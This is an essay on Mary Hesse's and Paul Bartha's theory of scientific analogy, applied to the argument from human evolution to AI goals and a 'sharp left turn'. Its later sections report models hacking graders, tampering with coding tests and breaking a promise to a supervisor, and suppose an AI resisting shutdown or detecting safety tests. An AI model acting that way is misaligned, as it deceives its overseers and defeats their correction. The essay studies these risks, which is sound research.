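# Mary Hesse's theory of scientific analogy and the arguments from evolution and humans to AI

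## How Hesse and Bartha judge an argument from analogy

Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly do not pursue it. So an AI trained towards a goal may not pursue that goal either.

The argument from evolution to AI training is an argument from analogy. It carries a result over from a system whose history people know, the source, to one they know less about, the target. Such arguments have a mixed record. Galileo saw shadows on the Moon that moved as mountain shadows do on Earth, and he correctly inferred that the Moon has mountains. The same kind of reasoning fails for the Moon's dark plains, which look like seas but hold no water. In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, proposed tests for when a similarity between two systems gives any reason to expect a further similarity. The philosopher Paul Bartha revised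 these tests in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010).

The argument from evolution starts from natural selection, in which heritable variants whose bearers leave more descendants become more common over the generations. An organism's inclusive genetic fitness is its success in passing on its genes, counting the copies that its relatives carry. The AI side of the argument concerns neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters. Gradient descent, the usual way to train them, measures the error in a network's output, calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce that error, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. Evolution is an outer process that builds a brain, and the brain's learning over a lifetime is an inner process. People who reason from humans to AI disagree about which of the two gradient descent resembles.

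### Billiard balls and gases

Hesse's book opens with a dialogue about whether physics needs models. One speaker follows Norman Campbell, an English physicist who held that a theory is worthless without an analogy to something already understood. The other follows Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher who saw a theory as a system of mathematical propositions that sums up experimental laws. The Duhemist grants that a mental picture may help a physicist find the equations, but thinks the picture can be discarded once they are found.

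Campbell's side of the debate rests on how a theory changes when it fails to fit the evidence. Abrantes (2004), in *Models and the Dynamics of Theories*, describes his main example, the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as many tiny elastic bodies in a box. The first version gave the molecules no size. It did not fit measurements of the viscosity of gases, so physicists gave the molecules a diameter. Campbell counted this change as a natural extension of the old theory because real elastic bodies have a size, so the analogy had already suggested it. If the theory is treated purely as mathematics, the same change is a repair.

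Hesse sorted the properties of the two systems into three groups. Billiard balls and gas molecules both move, collide and rebound, and these shared properties make up the positive analogy. The balls are also coloured and shiny, which molecules are not, so these properties belong to the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of properties of the balls that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the gas. The terms "positive" and "negative" come from John Maynard Keynes's 1921 treatise on probability, as John Norton notes in *The Material Theory of Induction*.

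Hesse answers the Duhemist with the neutral analogy. Physicists know a lot about how balls behave, and anything they have not yet checked in the gas is a candidate prediction about it. With the equations alone, a physicist can calculate new values from the existing terms but has no reason to add one new term rather than another. Hesse called the neutral analogy the theory's "growing points". Properties move between categories as research goes on. Frigg, in *Models and Theories* (2023), gives the example of the Moon's interior, where an Earth-like core belonged to the neutral analogy until researchers recently confirmed that it exists, which moved it to the positive analogy. Mary Morgan objected, in *The Technology of Analogical Models*, that Hesse left out the role of known differences, which mattered to the economist Irving Fisher when he built models of money from mechanical analogies.

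### Two columns

To judge an analogy Hesse wrote it out as a table, with the source on one side and the target on the other. Her comparison of sound and light goes roughly like this:

| Sound (source) | ← horizontal relation → | Light (target) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| echoes | known likeness | reflection |
| loudness | known likeness | brightness |
| pitch | known likeness | colour |
| travels through a medium, air | likeness to infer | travels through a medium, the "ether"? |
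| ↕ vertical relation: vibration of the air causes the features above | | ↕ vertical relation: does a similar cause operate here? |

Horizontal relations, which run across the table, are likenesses or differences between the two systems. Vertical relations run down a column and hold within one system. In most of Hesse's cases they are causal. Vibrating air bounces off a cliff and makes an echo; a larger vibration is louder, and a faster one has a higher pitch. The air therefore accounts for the three features above it in the table. Light has a counterpart to each of those features, so it was reasonable to expect a counterpart to the air as well. Nineteenth-century physicists did expect one, the ether. Physicists abandoned the ether after relativity theory, which shows that even a good analogy can lead to a false conclusion.

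The strength of an argument from analogy depends mostly on the vertical relations, which are the relations within each system. Nersessian (2015), in *The cognitive work of metaphor and analogy in scientific practice*, reports that psychologists have come to a similar view of how people reason. In their view, productive analogies rely largely on these relations and less on matches between single properties.

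Hesse also distinguished two kinds of horizontal relation. An echo resembles a reflection in a way that people noticed long before anyone had a theory of waves. She called a likeness of this observable sort a material analogy. In a formal analogy the two systems share a mathematical structure and perhaps nothing else. The stock example is a pair of laws:

- Ohm's law, Δv = iR: the voltage difference along a wire equals the current times a constant, the resistance.
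- Poiseuille's law, Δp = V̇k: the pressure difference along a pipe equals the volume of fluid that flows per second times a constant for that pipe.

These are the same equation with different letters, so whatever follows from it holds in both systems. For example, the resistances of two wires joined end to end add up, and so do the constants of two pipes joined end to end. The equation gives no reason to expect other properties to carry over. Water pours out of a cut pipe, but current does not pour out of a cut wire, and no one could have predicted that difference from the equation alone.

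The distinction between material and formal analogies is not sharp. According to Norton, Hesse counted pitch and colour as a material analogy, while Bartha uses the same pair to illustrate a formal one, because pitch plays the same role in the theory of sound as colour does in the theory of light. Frigg finds that a general definition of "material" amounts to little more than "not formal", though the meaning is usually clear in a particular case.

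### Hesse's three conditions

An acceptable argument from analogy, for Hesse, meets three conditions:

1. Material analogy. The likenesses between source and target include observable ones.
2. Causal link. Within the source, causes connect the shared features with the feature to be inferred, and there is no compelling prior reason to deny that causes of the same kind operate in the target.
3. No essential difference. Nobody has shown that the target lacks the properties and causal relations that are essential to the source.

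The history of heat is a good example of how the conditions work. In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries physicists thought of heat as a fluid. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones, much as a fluid flows from high pressure to low, and from this they concluded that heat is also conserved, meaning that the total amount stays the same as it moves. By the middle of the nineteenth century James Joule and others had shown that heat and mechanical work convert into each other, so heat is not conserved. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so on Hesse's view the analogy was no longer acceptable. It had looked strong until then, because the condition on essential differences can rule out an analogy only after somebody has found such a difference.

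Benjamin Franklin's argument about lightning is a harder case for Hesse. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path, its swift motion, its noise and its passage through metals. Pointed metal attracts the laboratory fluid. Nobody knew whether it also attracts lightning, so Franklin wrote, "Let the experiment be made." In 1752 French experimenters drew sparks from a tall iron rod under a thundercloud. Yet Franklin knew of no cause that connected the twelve properties to this attraction. He had only observed that they always went together in the laboratory. His argument therefore fails the causal condition, even though it was a good argument. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Bartha concludes that a strong correlation within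 the source can be enough.

Mathematical analogies fit Hesse's conditions even less well. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. A mathematician who knows this might reasonably, and correctly, guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. But mathematics contains no causes and does not use material analogy in Hesse's sense. A box also has an extra dimension, which seems to be an essential difference.

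So her conditions are too strict. They still improve on the older view, on which every likeness between two systems adds a little support.

### Why counting likenesses fails

John Stuart Mill held the older view that any resemblance not known to be irrelevant makes the conclusion somewhat more probable. David Hume had already said that differences make it less probable. Together, these views might suggest a rule that support rises with the number of likenesses and falls with the number of differences.

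Peter Achinstein, whose *Models, Analogies, and Theories* first appeared in 1964, gave a counterexample that compares the relation "has the same colour as" between swans with the relation "is congruent with" (has the same length as) between line segments. The relations are exactly alike in three ways: each thing bears the relation to itself; if A bears it to B, then B bears it to A; and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, then A bears it to C. Swans of the same colour commonly live in groups. By the rule, this gives some support to the idea that line segments of the same length are commonly found in groups too, which is absurd. The three likenesses are real, but they have nothing to do with why swans flock, so they lend no support, and adding more likenesses of the same kind would not help.

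A likeness can count against the conclusion. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay pointed to microbes in the frozen lakes of Antarctica as a reason to think that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was probably warmer 3.5 billion years ago, so the bitterly cold Mars of today is more like Antarctica than ancient Mars was. But the Antarctic microbes survive despite the cold, so the analogy gives better support for life on ancient Mars.

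The rule would have a problem even without these cases, because nobody has said how to count. Franklin's twelve properties could as easily be eight or twenty, depending on how one groups them.

### Bartha's two requirements

Bartha starts from the vertical relations. In his articulation model, the person who offers an analogy must spell out ("articulate") how the features of the source are related before comparing it with anything else. The model has two requirements.

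Prior association is a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. It may be a cause, but a mathematical proof or a strong correlation will also do, so Franklin's argument qualifies after all. Potential for generalization means there is reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target. A critical disanalogy, which is a known difference in a feature the prior association depends on, defeats this potential.

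The rectangle and the box show how this goes in practice. The prior association is a proof, and the easiest one is short. Call the sides of the rectangle a and b. Whatever their lengths,

4ab = (a + b)² − (a − b)².

If a rectangle with sides a and b has a fixed perimeter, a + b is also fixed. The area ab is then largest when a − b is zero, which makes the rectangle a square.

Writing out the proof shows that it depends on three facts: the area is a product, the perimeter holds a sum constant, and the equal pair has the greatest product of all pairs of positive numbers with a given sum. These are the critical features of the source. Other features, such as the rectangle's four corners, play no part in the proof.

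In the target, a box with edges a, b and c, the volume is abc, again a product. The surface area is 2(ab + bc + ca), so fixing it also holds a sum constant. A critic could object that this sum is made up of face areas while the volume is a product of edge lengths, whereas in the rectangle the same two lengths make up both the sum and the product. But a conjecture is worth pursuing as long as nothing rules out a similar connection, and this difference does not rule one out.

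The critic has an answer in this case, because the product of the three face areas is (abc)², the square of the volume. The problem is again to maximize a product whose factors have a fixed sum. If two of the faces differ in area, replacing both areas with their average keeps the sum the same and, by the result about rectangles, increases the product. The largest box therefore has three equal face areas, which makes it a cube.

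Hesse's mistake was to apply her condition on essential differences to the pair of systems as a whole, regardless of the inference being made. The extra dimension did not undermine the conjecture about the cube. But suppose someone reasons that because doubling the side of a square multiplies its area by four, doubling the edge of a cube multiplies its volume by four. The correct factor is eight. The source, target and difference are the same as before, but here the difference defeats the inference, because the factor depends on the number of dimensions. Heat is a similar case. Joule's discovery defeated the inference that heat is an indestructible substance, but not Joseph Fourier's equations for how heat spreads through a solid, which also came from the comparison with a flowing liquid. Those equations survived because the total amount of heat does stay constant where no work is being done.

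The same holds for evolution and AI training. They differ in what they change (genes or numerical parameters) and in how long they take (hundreds of millions of years or months). These differences don't count for or against the opening argument until someone identifies what led humans away from fitness. Only then can we ask whether the same cause is present in training. Norton thinks a good analogy is supported by local facts rather than any general scheme, but he agrees with Bartha at least that the relations within each system matter more than the resemblances between them.

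### Worth investigating, or probable

An argument from analogy makes its conclusion "plausible", and Bartha distinguishes two meanings of the word. On the probabilistic conception, a plausible claim deserves a certain degree of belief, which one could in principle express as a probability. On the modal conception, a plausible claim is one we have enough reason to take seriously and investigate further, without saying how likely it is.

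Joseph Priestley's argument about electric force is of the modal kind. In 1769 Priestley considered why a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence on anything inside it. A hollow shell of uniform density likewise exerts no gravitational force on anything inside it, and gravity weakens with the square of the distance, so Priestley suggested that electric force does too. Many other laws were compatible with what people knew at the time. Priestley used the analogy to choose which law to test, so asking whether it made that law 30 or 60 per cent probable misses its purpose.

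The two can conflict over a single argument. Thomas Reid observed in 1785 that the other planets circle the Sun and turn on their axes as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and he thought it "not unreasonable" that they have inhabitants. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found this suggestive because Reid claimed so little. Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew next to nothing about the properties of planets that might bear on life.

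Hesse offered no measure of how much support an analogy gives. Her conditions suit the modal use best, because an argument either meets them or does not. Bartha (2015) writes in *Analogy in the natural sciences* that Hesse was already sceptical in the 1960s about fitting analogy into the formal theories of confirmation then current, and that she grew more pessimistic about a logic of induction over the following decades. Bartha does try to compare arguments that have passed the first screening, by how strong the prior association is, how much of it the positive analogy covers, and whether other analogies support the same conclusion.

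The argument from evolution, as stated at the start, concludes that trained AIs *might* not pursue what people train them for. This conclusion requires an explanation of the human case and no known difference that would keep the same explanation from applying to AI. People who hold that trained AIs *probably* will not pursue what they are trained for must also show how reliably the cause in that explanation produces this result, and how much of that cause is present in training.

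## Evolution as evidence about what AIs will want

The best-known version of the argument from evolution is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that people would by default lose control of an AI much more capable than themselves, partly because you don't get what you train for. Our ancestors were more likely to survive if they found energy-rich food, but natural selection gave them a taste for sugar rather than a desire for energy itself. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Selection also favoured people who liked sex, and their descendants invented birth control.

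According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the parallel with AI is that developers can't directly install a wish to help people and can only reward outward signs of it, such as a user's approval. An AI with more power than it had in training might find that drugging people is the best way to get approval, or it might want something as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares stressed that there had always been a small difference between what people liked to eat and what was good for them, and that technology made it large by letting them make Oreos and Doritos.

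In Hesse's layout the argument looks like this:

| Human evolution (source) | ← horizontal relation → | AI training (target) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| selection keeps genes whose bearers leave more descendants | known likeness | gradient descent keeps changes that improve a score |
| selection depends on what organisms do, whatever their motives | known likeness | the score depends on outputs, whatever produces them |
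| technology gave humans options their ancestors lacked | likeness expected as AIs become more capable | AIs get options they lacked in training |
| humans mostly do not pursue fitness | likeness to infer | AIs will not pursue... what? |
| ↕ vertical relation: whatever led humans away from fitness | | ↕ vertical relation: does a similar cause operate here? |

### What corresponds to fitness?

In AI training, fitness could correspond either to the training signal, which is the score that training actually raises, or to the designers' intentions, which the score is meant to capture. Evolution has no designer, so people could have drifted away only from fitness, whereas an AI could drift away from the training signal or from the designers' intentions, and these can conflict. For example, a company that wants working programs might train a model to write them and score it by whether they pass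 certain tests. A model that secretly edits the tests would get a high score without giving the company working programs.

The two matchings predict different things about such a model. If fitness corresponds to the signal, the model should care less about scores themselves than about things that went along with high scores in training, as humans care about sweetness and sex. A model that wanted the score itself would be like a person who cared only about leaving descendants. Very few people are like this, so few models should be.

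If fitness corresponds to the designers' intentions, the prediction is only that the AI will want something other than what its designers want. A model that wanted the score itself would confirm this.

Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that AIs won't want what their developers intend. The human evidence more naturally suggests that AIs won't care about their training scores, since selection acted on leaving descendants much as training acts on scores. But a model that doesn't care about its score could still want what its developers intend. Helpfulness also correlates with high scores, so the model might care about being helpful instead, which would be good news.

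### Three links in the explanation

Bartha's first requirement is a prior association, here an explanation of how humans came to want things other than fitness. The usual explanation has three parts:

1. Early humans could not represent fitness, so selection could not make them want it.
2. Substitute drives, such as a taste for sugar, led to fitness well enough in the conditions of the time.
3. New options later separated the drives from fitness.

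Yudkowsky discussed the inability to represent fitness in an earlier essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*. In principle, people could eat because they had worked out that food is necessary for reproduction, and they would then stop eating sweets once sweets became harmful. But this takes a mind that can trace the effects of a meal through to its own descendants, and such a mind is hard to build. Even evolutionary theorists need abstract reasoning to connect a trait with reproductive success, while an inborn liking for sugar works without it.

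This part of the explanation applies poorly to current AI. A language model first learns to predict enormous amounts of text, including text about how companies train AI. It then goes through reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely if they earn a high score from a grader, usually an automated one. By then the model can represent both the grader and the designers' wishes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3. A user asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

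Modern humans can represent fitness, but they mostly don't pursue it. Their basic drives evolved long before anyone had the concept, so selection couldn't make them want fitness itself. A language model already has the concepts of a high score and of what its designers want when reinforcement learning begins, so that obstacle is absent. Training still may not make the model want either one.

Some AI systems do learn substitutes that work well enough. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent whose designers rewarded it for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. They also mention a system for diagnosing pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray.

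*The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, discusses how common such cases should be. The optimist argues that selection supplies very little information, only which genes spread, whereas developers can supply billions of examples of the output they want. More information leaves fewer substitutes that fit. This seems right, but it depends more on the variety of the examples than on their number. For example, a million more levels with the coin on the right would not have taught the agent to seek the coin rather than move right.

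AIs will likely get new options, but nobody can yet observe what very capable AIs would do with them. Whether those AIs would drift from their training target depends on what they want by then, which the analogy was supposed to help predict.

### Did humans abandon fitness?

Some critics think the argument gets the human case wrong. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell argues that humans did not abandon fitness. The human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion now. Designers might be very happy with an AI that served their purposes as well as humans have served the spread of human genes.

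The other side can point out that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in much of the world, and that people in rich countries could raise many more children if they wanted to. Both sides have their facts right. Humans reproduce far more than a species that ignored reproduction would, and far less than one that aimed only at reproducing. The argument from evolution leaves open which comparison matters.

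Another objection is that fitness was never a target. Selection favours thick fur in a cold climate and thin fur if the climate warms. On this view, "fitness" is only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait at a given time and place, so humans never had a single goal to abandon. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* makes a similar point with cows. A farmer breeds cows for milk, though one could insist that the farmer is "really" breeding them for fitness, since the cows that give the most milk have the most calves. If we describe nature the way we describe the farmer, then selection favoured humans who mated, gathered food, made allies and avoided disease, all of which humans still want to do.

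A decent reply is that thick fur spread in the cold because it helped animals survive and reproduce, and thin fur spread in the warmth for the same reason. People mean this shared reason when they say that selection optimises fitness.

The argument also works without the disputed word. A liking for sweetness spread because sweet food contained energy, and it persists with sucralose, which provides none. This shows that a drive can outlast the effect for which selection favoured it. Sucralose is a weaker example than the book's other one, birth control, because people who already eat too much may be better off without the energy, while birth control more directly reduces the number of descendants. This narrower version of the argument shows that a trained system's behaviour may depart from its original function when conditions change, but not that the departure will be so large that nothing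 of the function remains.

### Separate training runs

Quintin Pope accepts that human values have diverged greatly from fitness, but denies that this is any evidence about AI. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) contains two distinct objections.

One difference between evolution and AI training is that natural selection acts only on genes, while a person's values come from what the brain learns over a lifetime. Gradient descent acts directly on the parameters that produce the AI's behaviour.

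The other is that people misdescribe what happened when the environment changed, saying that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then "deployed" them in the modern one, where they misbehaved. But no ancestral human was moved to the modern world. A modern person's brain starts fresh and learns from modern experience, including eating ice cream. So Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as the results of two separate training runs. Two runs on different data will naturally produce different behaviour, and the difference is no evidence about what one trained system does when its surroundings change.

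Some of the drives behind human behaviour did stay the same while the options changed, as the third part of the explanation requires. If none had, the disanalogy would be critical. Some people met the new options as adults. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and within a few years millions of women who had grown up without it were taking it, so they didn't need a modern childhood to want it. Newborns today also have much the same liking for sweetness as newborns did 50,000 years ago.

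The objection about genes is more serious. If genes set up the learning and the training happens over a lifetime, then gradient descent resembles the lifetime, and selection resembles whatever chose the learning method and the rewards, which in AI is the designers. On this reading, the human case gives no direct evidence that a learner fails to pursue its training signal. It might still be evidence about whether a learner does what its designers intended. Selection made sweetness pleasurable because sweet foods supplied calories, and people who learned from that reward ended up drinking diet cola, which supplies almost none. However, human designers can try to foresee such outcomes, which selection could not do.

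### An illustration or a measure of difficulty?

The philosopher Will MacAskill based his criticism of the book on such differences. MacAskill thinks the analogy is fine for giving laypeople the gist of AI training, or for showing that a system trained to do something won't automatically keep doing it in new conditions, but that it's a bad guide to how hard it is to give an AI the right goals. AI developers are trying to build systems that will pursue the intended goals in unfamiliar environments, whereas evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would maximise fitness in such environments. Developers can test a model in many environments, including ones designed to make it fail, partly look inside it, and shape its behaviour in much finer detail. They can also train against a desire for power or self-replication, which natural selection strongly favours.

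Defenders of the book reply that this mistakes the role of the analogy. They read it as supporting only the first step of a longer argument, that the relation between training and the resulting preferences is complicated and poorly understood. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the book's further claims that some complications are hard to spot and fix, and that others appear only after an AI has reflected on its own goals or built further AIs. A critic of this defence answered that the book is much less precise than that, and that if its argument concerned only a bare training process, it would need to explain what happens when developers inspect the results and make corrections.

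MIRI's side responds that the developers' tools are real but insufficient. The tools tend to produce shallow fixes, such as good behaviour that breaks down when the user switches to Portuguese. Nobody can safely test how an AI would act given a real chance to take over, either. If the chance is real, the test is as dangerous as the thing it tests for, and if it is fake, a capable AI may notice.

These replies may well be right, but they are claims about AI, and the human case doesn't support them. The sucralose example, for instance, doesn't show whether a safety fix will still work in another language. So MacAskill's point about difficulty stands, even if the defenders are right about the structure of the book's argument. In Bartha's terms, the analogy makes the failure worth taking seriously, but showing how likely it is requires another kind of evidence.

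### Does shared mathematics help?

Some people defend the analogy by pointing out that natural selection and gradient descent are the same mathematical process under certain assumptions. This is a formal analogy in Hesse's sense.

Describe an organism's genes by a list of numbers θ, and let F(θ) be its fitness. A mutation adds a small random change δ, equally likely in every direction. To a good approximation the mutation changes fitness by δ · ∇F, where ∇F, the gradient, points in the direction in which fitness rises fastest. Most mutations die out by chance, but a helpful one is slightly more likely to spread through the population. For small changes we can write the probability of spreading as

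p ≈ p₀ + k(δ · ∇F),

where p₀ is the probability for a mutation that makes no difference and k is a positive constant. The average change in θ per mutation is the average of δ times p. The p₀ part averages to zero because mutations have no preferred direction, which leaves

average change ≈ kσ²∇F,

where σ² measures the typical size of mutations. So on average selection takes a small step up the gradient of fitness. Stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that estimates the error from a random sample of examples, takes a small step down the gradient of the error on average.

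The simplest version of the proof assumes that each mutation either spreads through the whole population or disappears before the next one arises. Another version allows many mutations at once, provided that organisms can swap genes freely. All versions require small mutations, and they leave out new species, changes in fitness as the population changes, and learning within a lifetime. Critics add that the randomness and the step sizes behave differently in evolution and gradient descent. One critic thought the two processes shared little more than local search with some randomness. That's too harsh, since evolution's steps do point along the gradient on average.

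Does any conclusion about goals follow from the equation? One does. If two designs behave identically in every situation that arises, they have the same fitness, and nothing pushes the process from one to the other. The same goes for two AIs that give the same outputs throughout training. So neither process can tell a creature that wants the target from one that wants a perfect substitute. (You don't need the equation to see this. It holds for any process that judges only behaviour.)

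The equation does not determine which of the two designs will arise. That depends on how the numbers produce behaviour, and the systems do this very differently. A gene alters a protein, which alters how a brain grows, and the brain then learns for decades. A network computes its output directly from its parameters, in a limited number of steps. Using the equation to predict an AI's goals from human ones is like predicting that current will pour out of a cut wire because water pours out of a cut pipe.

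### A direct test

Researchers can study what a trained model pursues without relying on any analogy. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes models care about what the grader rewards. This is normally hard to tell, because a model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

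They therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards some behaviour and a company leadership that prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two. The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it) − (rate when the leadership favours it).

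The conflict between the grader and users matters because a model given documents about the grader alone might infer that users also want the rewarded behaviour, and adopt it for that reason.

The team applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. They began with coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, although the evidence for a rise was mixed on two of the four main sets. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, without a grader, so the later models had not simply become more obedient to whatever authority they read about.

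A further experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed the tool to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
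| early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Redwood Research had rewarded gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, for passing coding tests until it learned to tamper with them. The retrained model's average grader gap on one point of style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

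These results count against the version of the analogy that matches fitness to the training signal. That version predicts that a model will care about things that correlated with high scores and be fairly indifferent to the grader itself. The late version of o3 is closer to the person at the sperm bank. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks. The gap also does not show whether a model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a desire for reward on the current task is only one of several similar motivations that are about equally plausible. Still, a human with the equivalent of any of these motivations would be unusually interested in fitness.

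The version that matches fitness to the designers' intentions does better. It predicts that a model will depart from what its developers want, and in the promise experiment the late model mostly did so when its documents put the grader in conflict with the leadership. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction was right in this case, but the model's departure had a different cause from the one in human evolution. Humans drifted away from fitness because they could not represent it and relied on substitutes. The o3 model could represent its grader, and in some of its written reasoning it recalled what the leadership wanted and chose what the grader would reward.

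## Evolution as evidence for a sudden leap in AI ability

The o3 model in those experiments became more capable step by step. Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicted that at some point an AI will improve much more abruptly, and called this the "sharp left turn". The prediction has two parts:

1. An AI's abilities will suddenly generalise far beyond its training, enough for it to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology.
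2. Its alignment, meaning its tendency to do what its developers intend, will not generalise with them.

Human evolution is his main example of both. Humans reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering, and their machines fly faster and higher, and carry more cargo, than any animal. Humans also became able to reason about genetic fitness, but mostly did not start pursuing it.

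Either claim could be true without the other, since an AI's goals could survive a leap in its abilities or go wrong during slow progress. Soares does not assume that the AI would redesign itself, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to rewire their brains.

He expects the leap because AI systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well from many different tasks. Systems with very different training should therefore develop similar general skills, but nothing comparable leads them to the same goals. For example, a team might train an AI to let certain characters switch it off in many video games, and succeed in every game. Once the AI can plan well in the real world, it may realise that it can't achieve much while switched off, and start to resist.

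### Would an AI's goals keep up?

Yudkowsky's reason for the second claim is that false beliefs cause problems for an AI, while unwanted goals don't. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, written at the AI company Goodfire, illustrates this with a model that has wrongly learned that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with a 2. If the model relies on this belief while modelling a suspension bridge, its results will be wrong, and it can track down the mistake. If training has also made the model want people to depend on it, the model may notice this desire, but nothing has gone wrong by the standard of what it wants.

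Humans behave in much the same way. Adrenaline helps people escape a tiger but hurts their performance on a maths test, so they try to calm down before tests. But they don't give up condoms to correct the mismatch between their desires and their genes' success.

Beren Millidge argued the opposite in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). Judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one. Young children know what they want long before they can get it. In AI training, the part that scores outputs is often a small addition to a much larger model, which suggests that scoring is easier. An AI that is unsure whether an outcome is good can also assume that it's bad, but it has no similar default when it is unsure how to build a bridge.

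These are good reasons to expect capable AIs to understand human values. But Yudkowsky's argument is about whether AIs will act on those values, and an AI can judge an outcome correctly without caring about it. The o3 model sometimes recalled what the company's leadership wanted and then did what the grader would reward. Good judgement helps if developers use it to correct the AI during training, but Millidge cautions that an AI trained hard against a scoring model may find outputs that the model wrongly scores highly.

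OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provides some early evidence on how far the effects of one kind of alignment training extend. Researchers gave a model extra training on documents meant to make it more aligned or, for comparison, less aligned. The two versions differed clearly in tests close to the training material, differed less in tests further from it, and scored about the same in realistic chats and agent tasks. These results count against the method, at least for this model, but the experiment involved no leap in ability.

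### Pope's explanation of the human leap

The first claim depends more heavily on evolution. Quintin Pope thinks the human leap had a cause that AI development lacks. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* argues that in most species, what an animal learns disappears when it dies, and only its genes carry information to the next generation. Human culture got around this limit by letting children start from some of what earlier generations learned.

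The effect was huge because brains learn so much faster than genomes change. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds. That gives a little over 1.2 billion updates in the time it takes selection to make one. Suppose culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of this:

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000.

So culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. The inputs are guesses, and it isn't obvious that one brain update is worth as much as one generation of selection (Pope thinks it is probably worth more). But the margin is wide enough that, on the same assumptions, culture would still advance twelve times as fast as genetic change if it kept only one part in 100 million.

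Laid out as an analogy, Pope's case looks like this:

| Human leap (source) | ← horizontal relation → | AI development (target) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a brain makes over a billion updates for each step of selection | known difference | training adjusts the AI's parameters directly |
| most of what a brain learns disappears at death | known difference | developers keep and copy the trained parameters |
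| progress leapt once culture preserved some learning | likeness to infer | AI abilities leap |
| ↕ vertical relation: removing a bottleneck caused the leap | | ↕ vertical relation: is there a similar bottleneck to remove? |

Developers usually train a new model from scratch, so they do discard the training of earlier models. Pope answers that each leading model uses far more computing power than the one before. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about 11 per cent as much as the newest (a tenth, plus a hundredth, and so on), so reusing all that work would not help much.

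To get a leap by the same mechanism as the human one, Pope says, developers would have to:

1. deliberately build a learner inside the AI whose own training objective makes no mention of human values;
2. give this inner learner billions of times more optimisation power than the process that trains it;
3. let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from that outer process.

No sensible developer would do this, even one who cared only about ability. One well-known method for putting one learning process inside another used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner process as on the outer. Later work got about the same performance with almost none of the inner computing.

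Pope still thinks that AI progress could become very fast, because AIs could contribute to AI research or seek out new training data for themselves. AIs already contribute to research, since they now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. But Pope expects a smaller jump from either route than humans got from culture, and thinks researchers should study both by experimenting on current AI.

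### When a known cause settles the matter

Pope concludes more generally that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then the human leap is no evidence about how fast AI will progress. He imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers, who don't use landmines, can't learn anything from this about whether their own cars will explode.

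Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, similarly argued that a good scientific analogy rests on a particular fact that covers both systems. Through a telescope, Galileo saw points of light appear in the dark part of the Moon, grow, and join the advancing edge of the sunlit part, much as mountain peaks on Earth catch the sunrise. He could infer that the Moon has mountains because straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. The same fact let him calculate the mountains' heights using triangles, and he got about four miles for the highest. The Earth hardly matters to the argument, since Norton points out that a face turning towards a lantern, with the nose lit first, would have done just as well.

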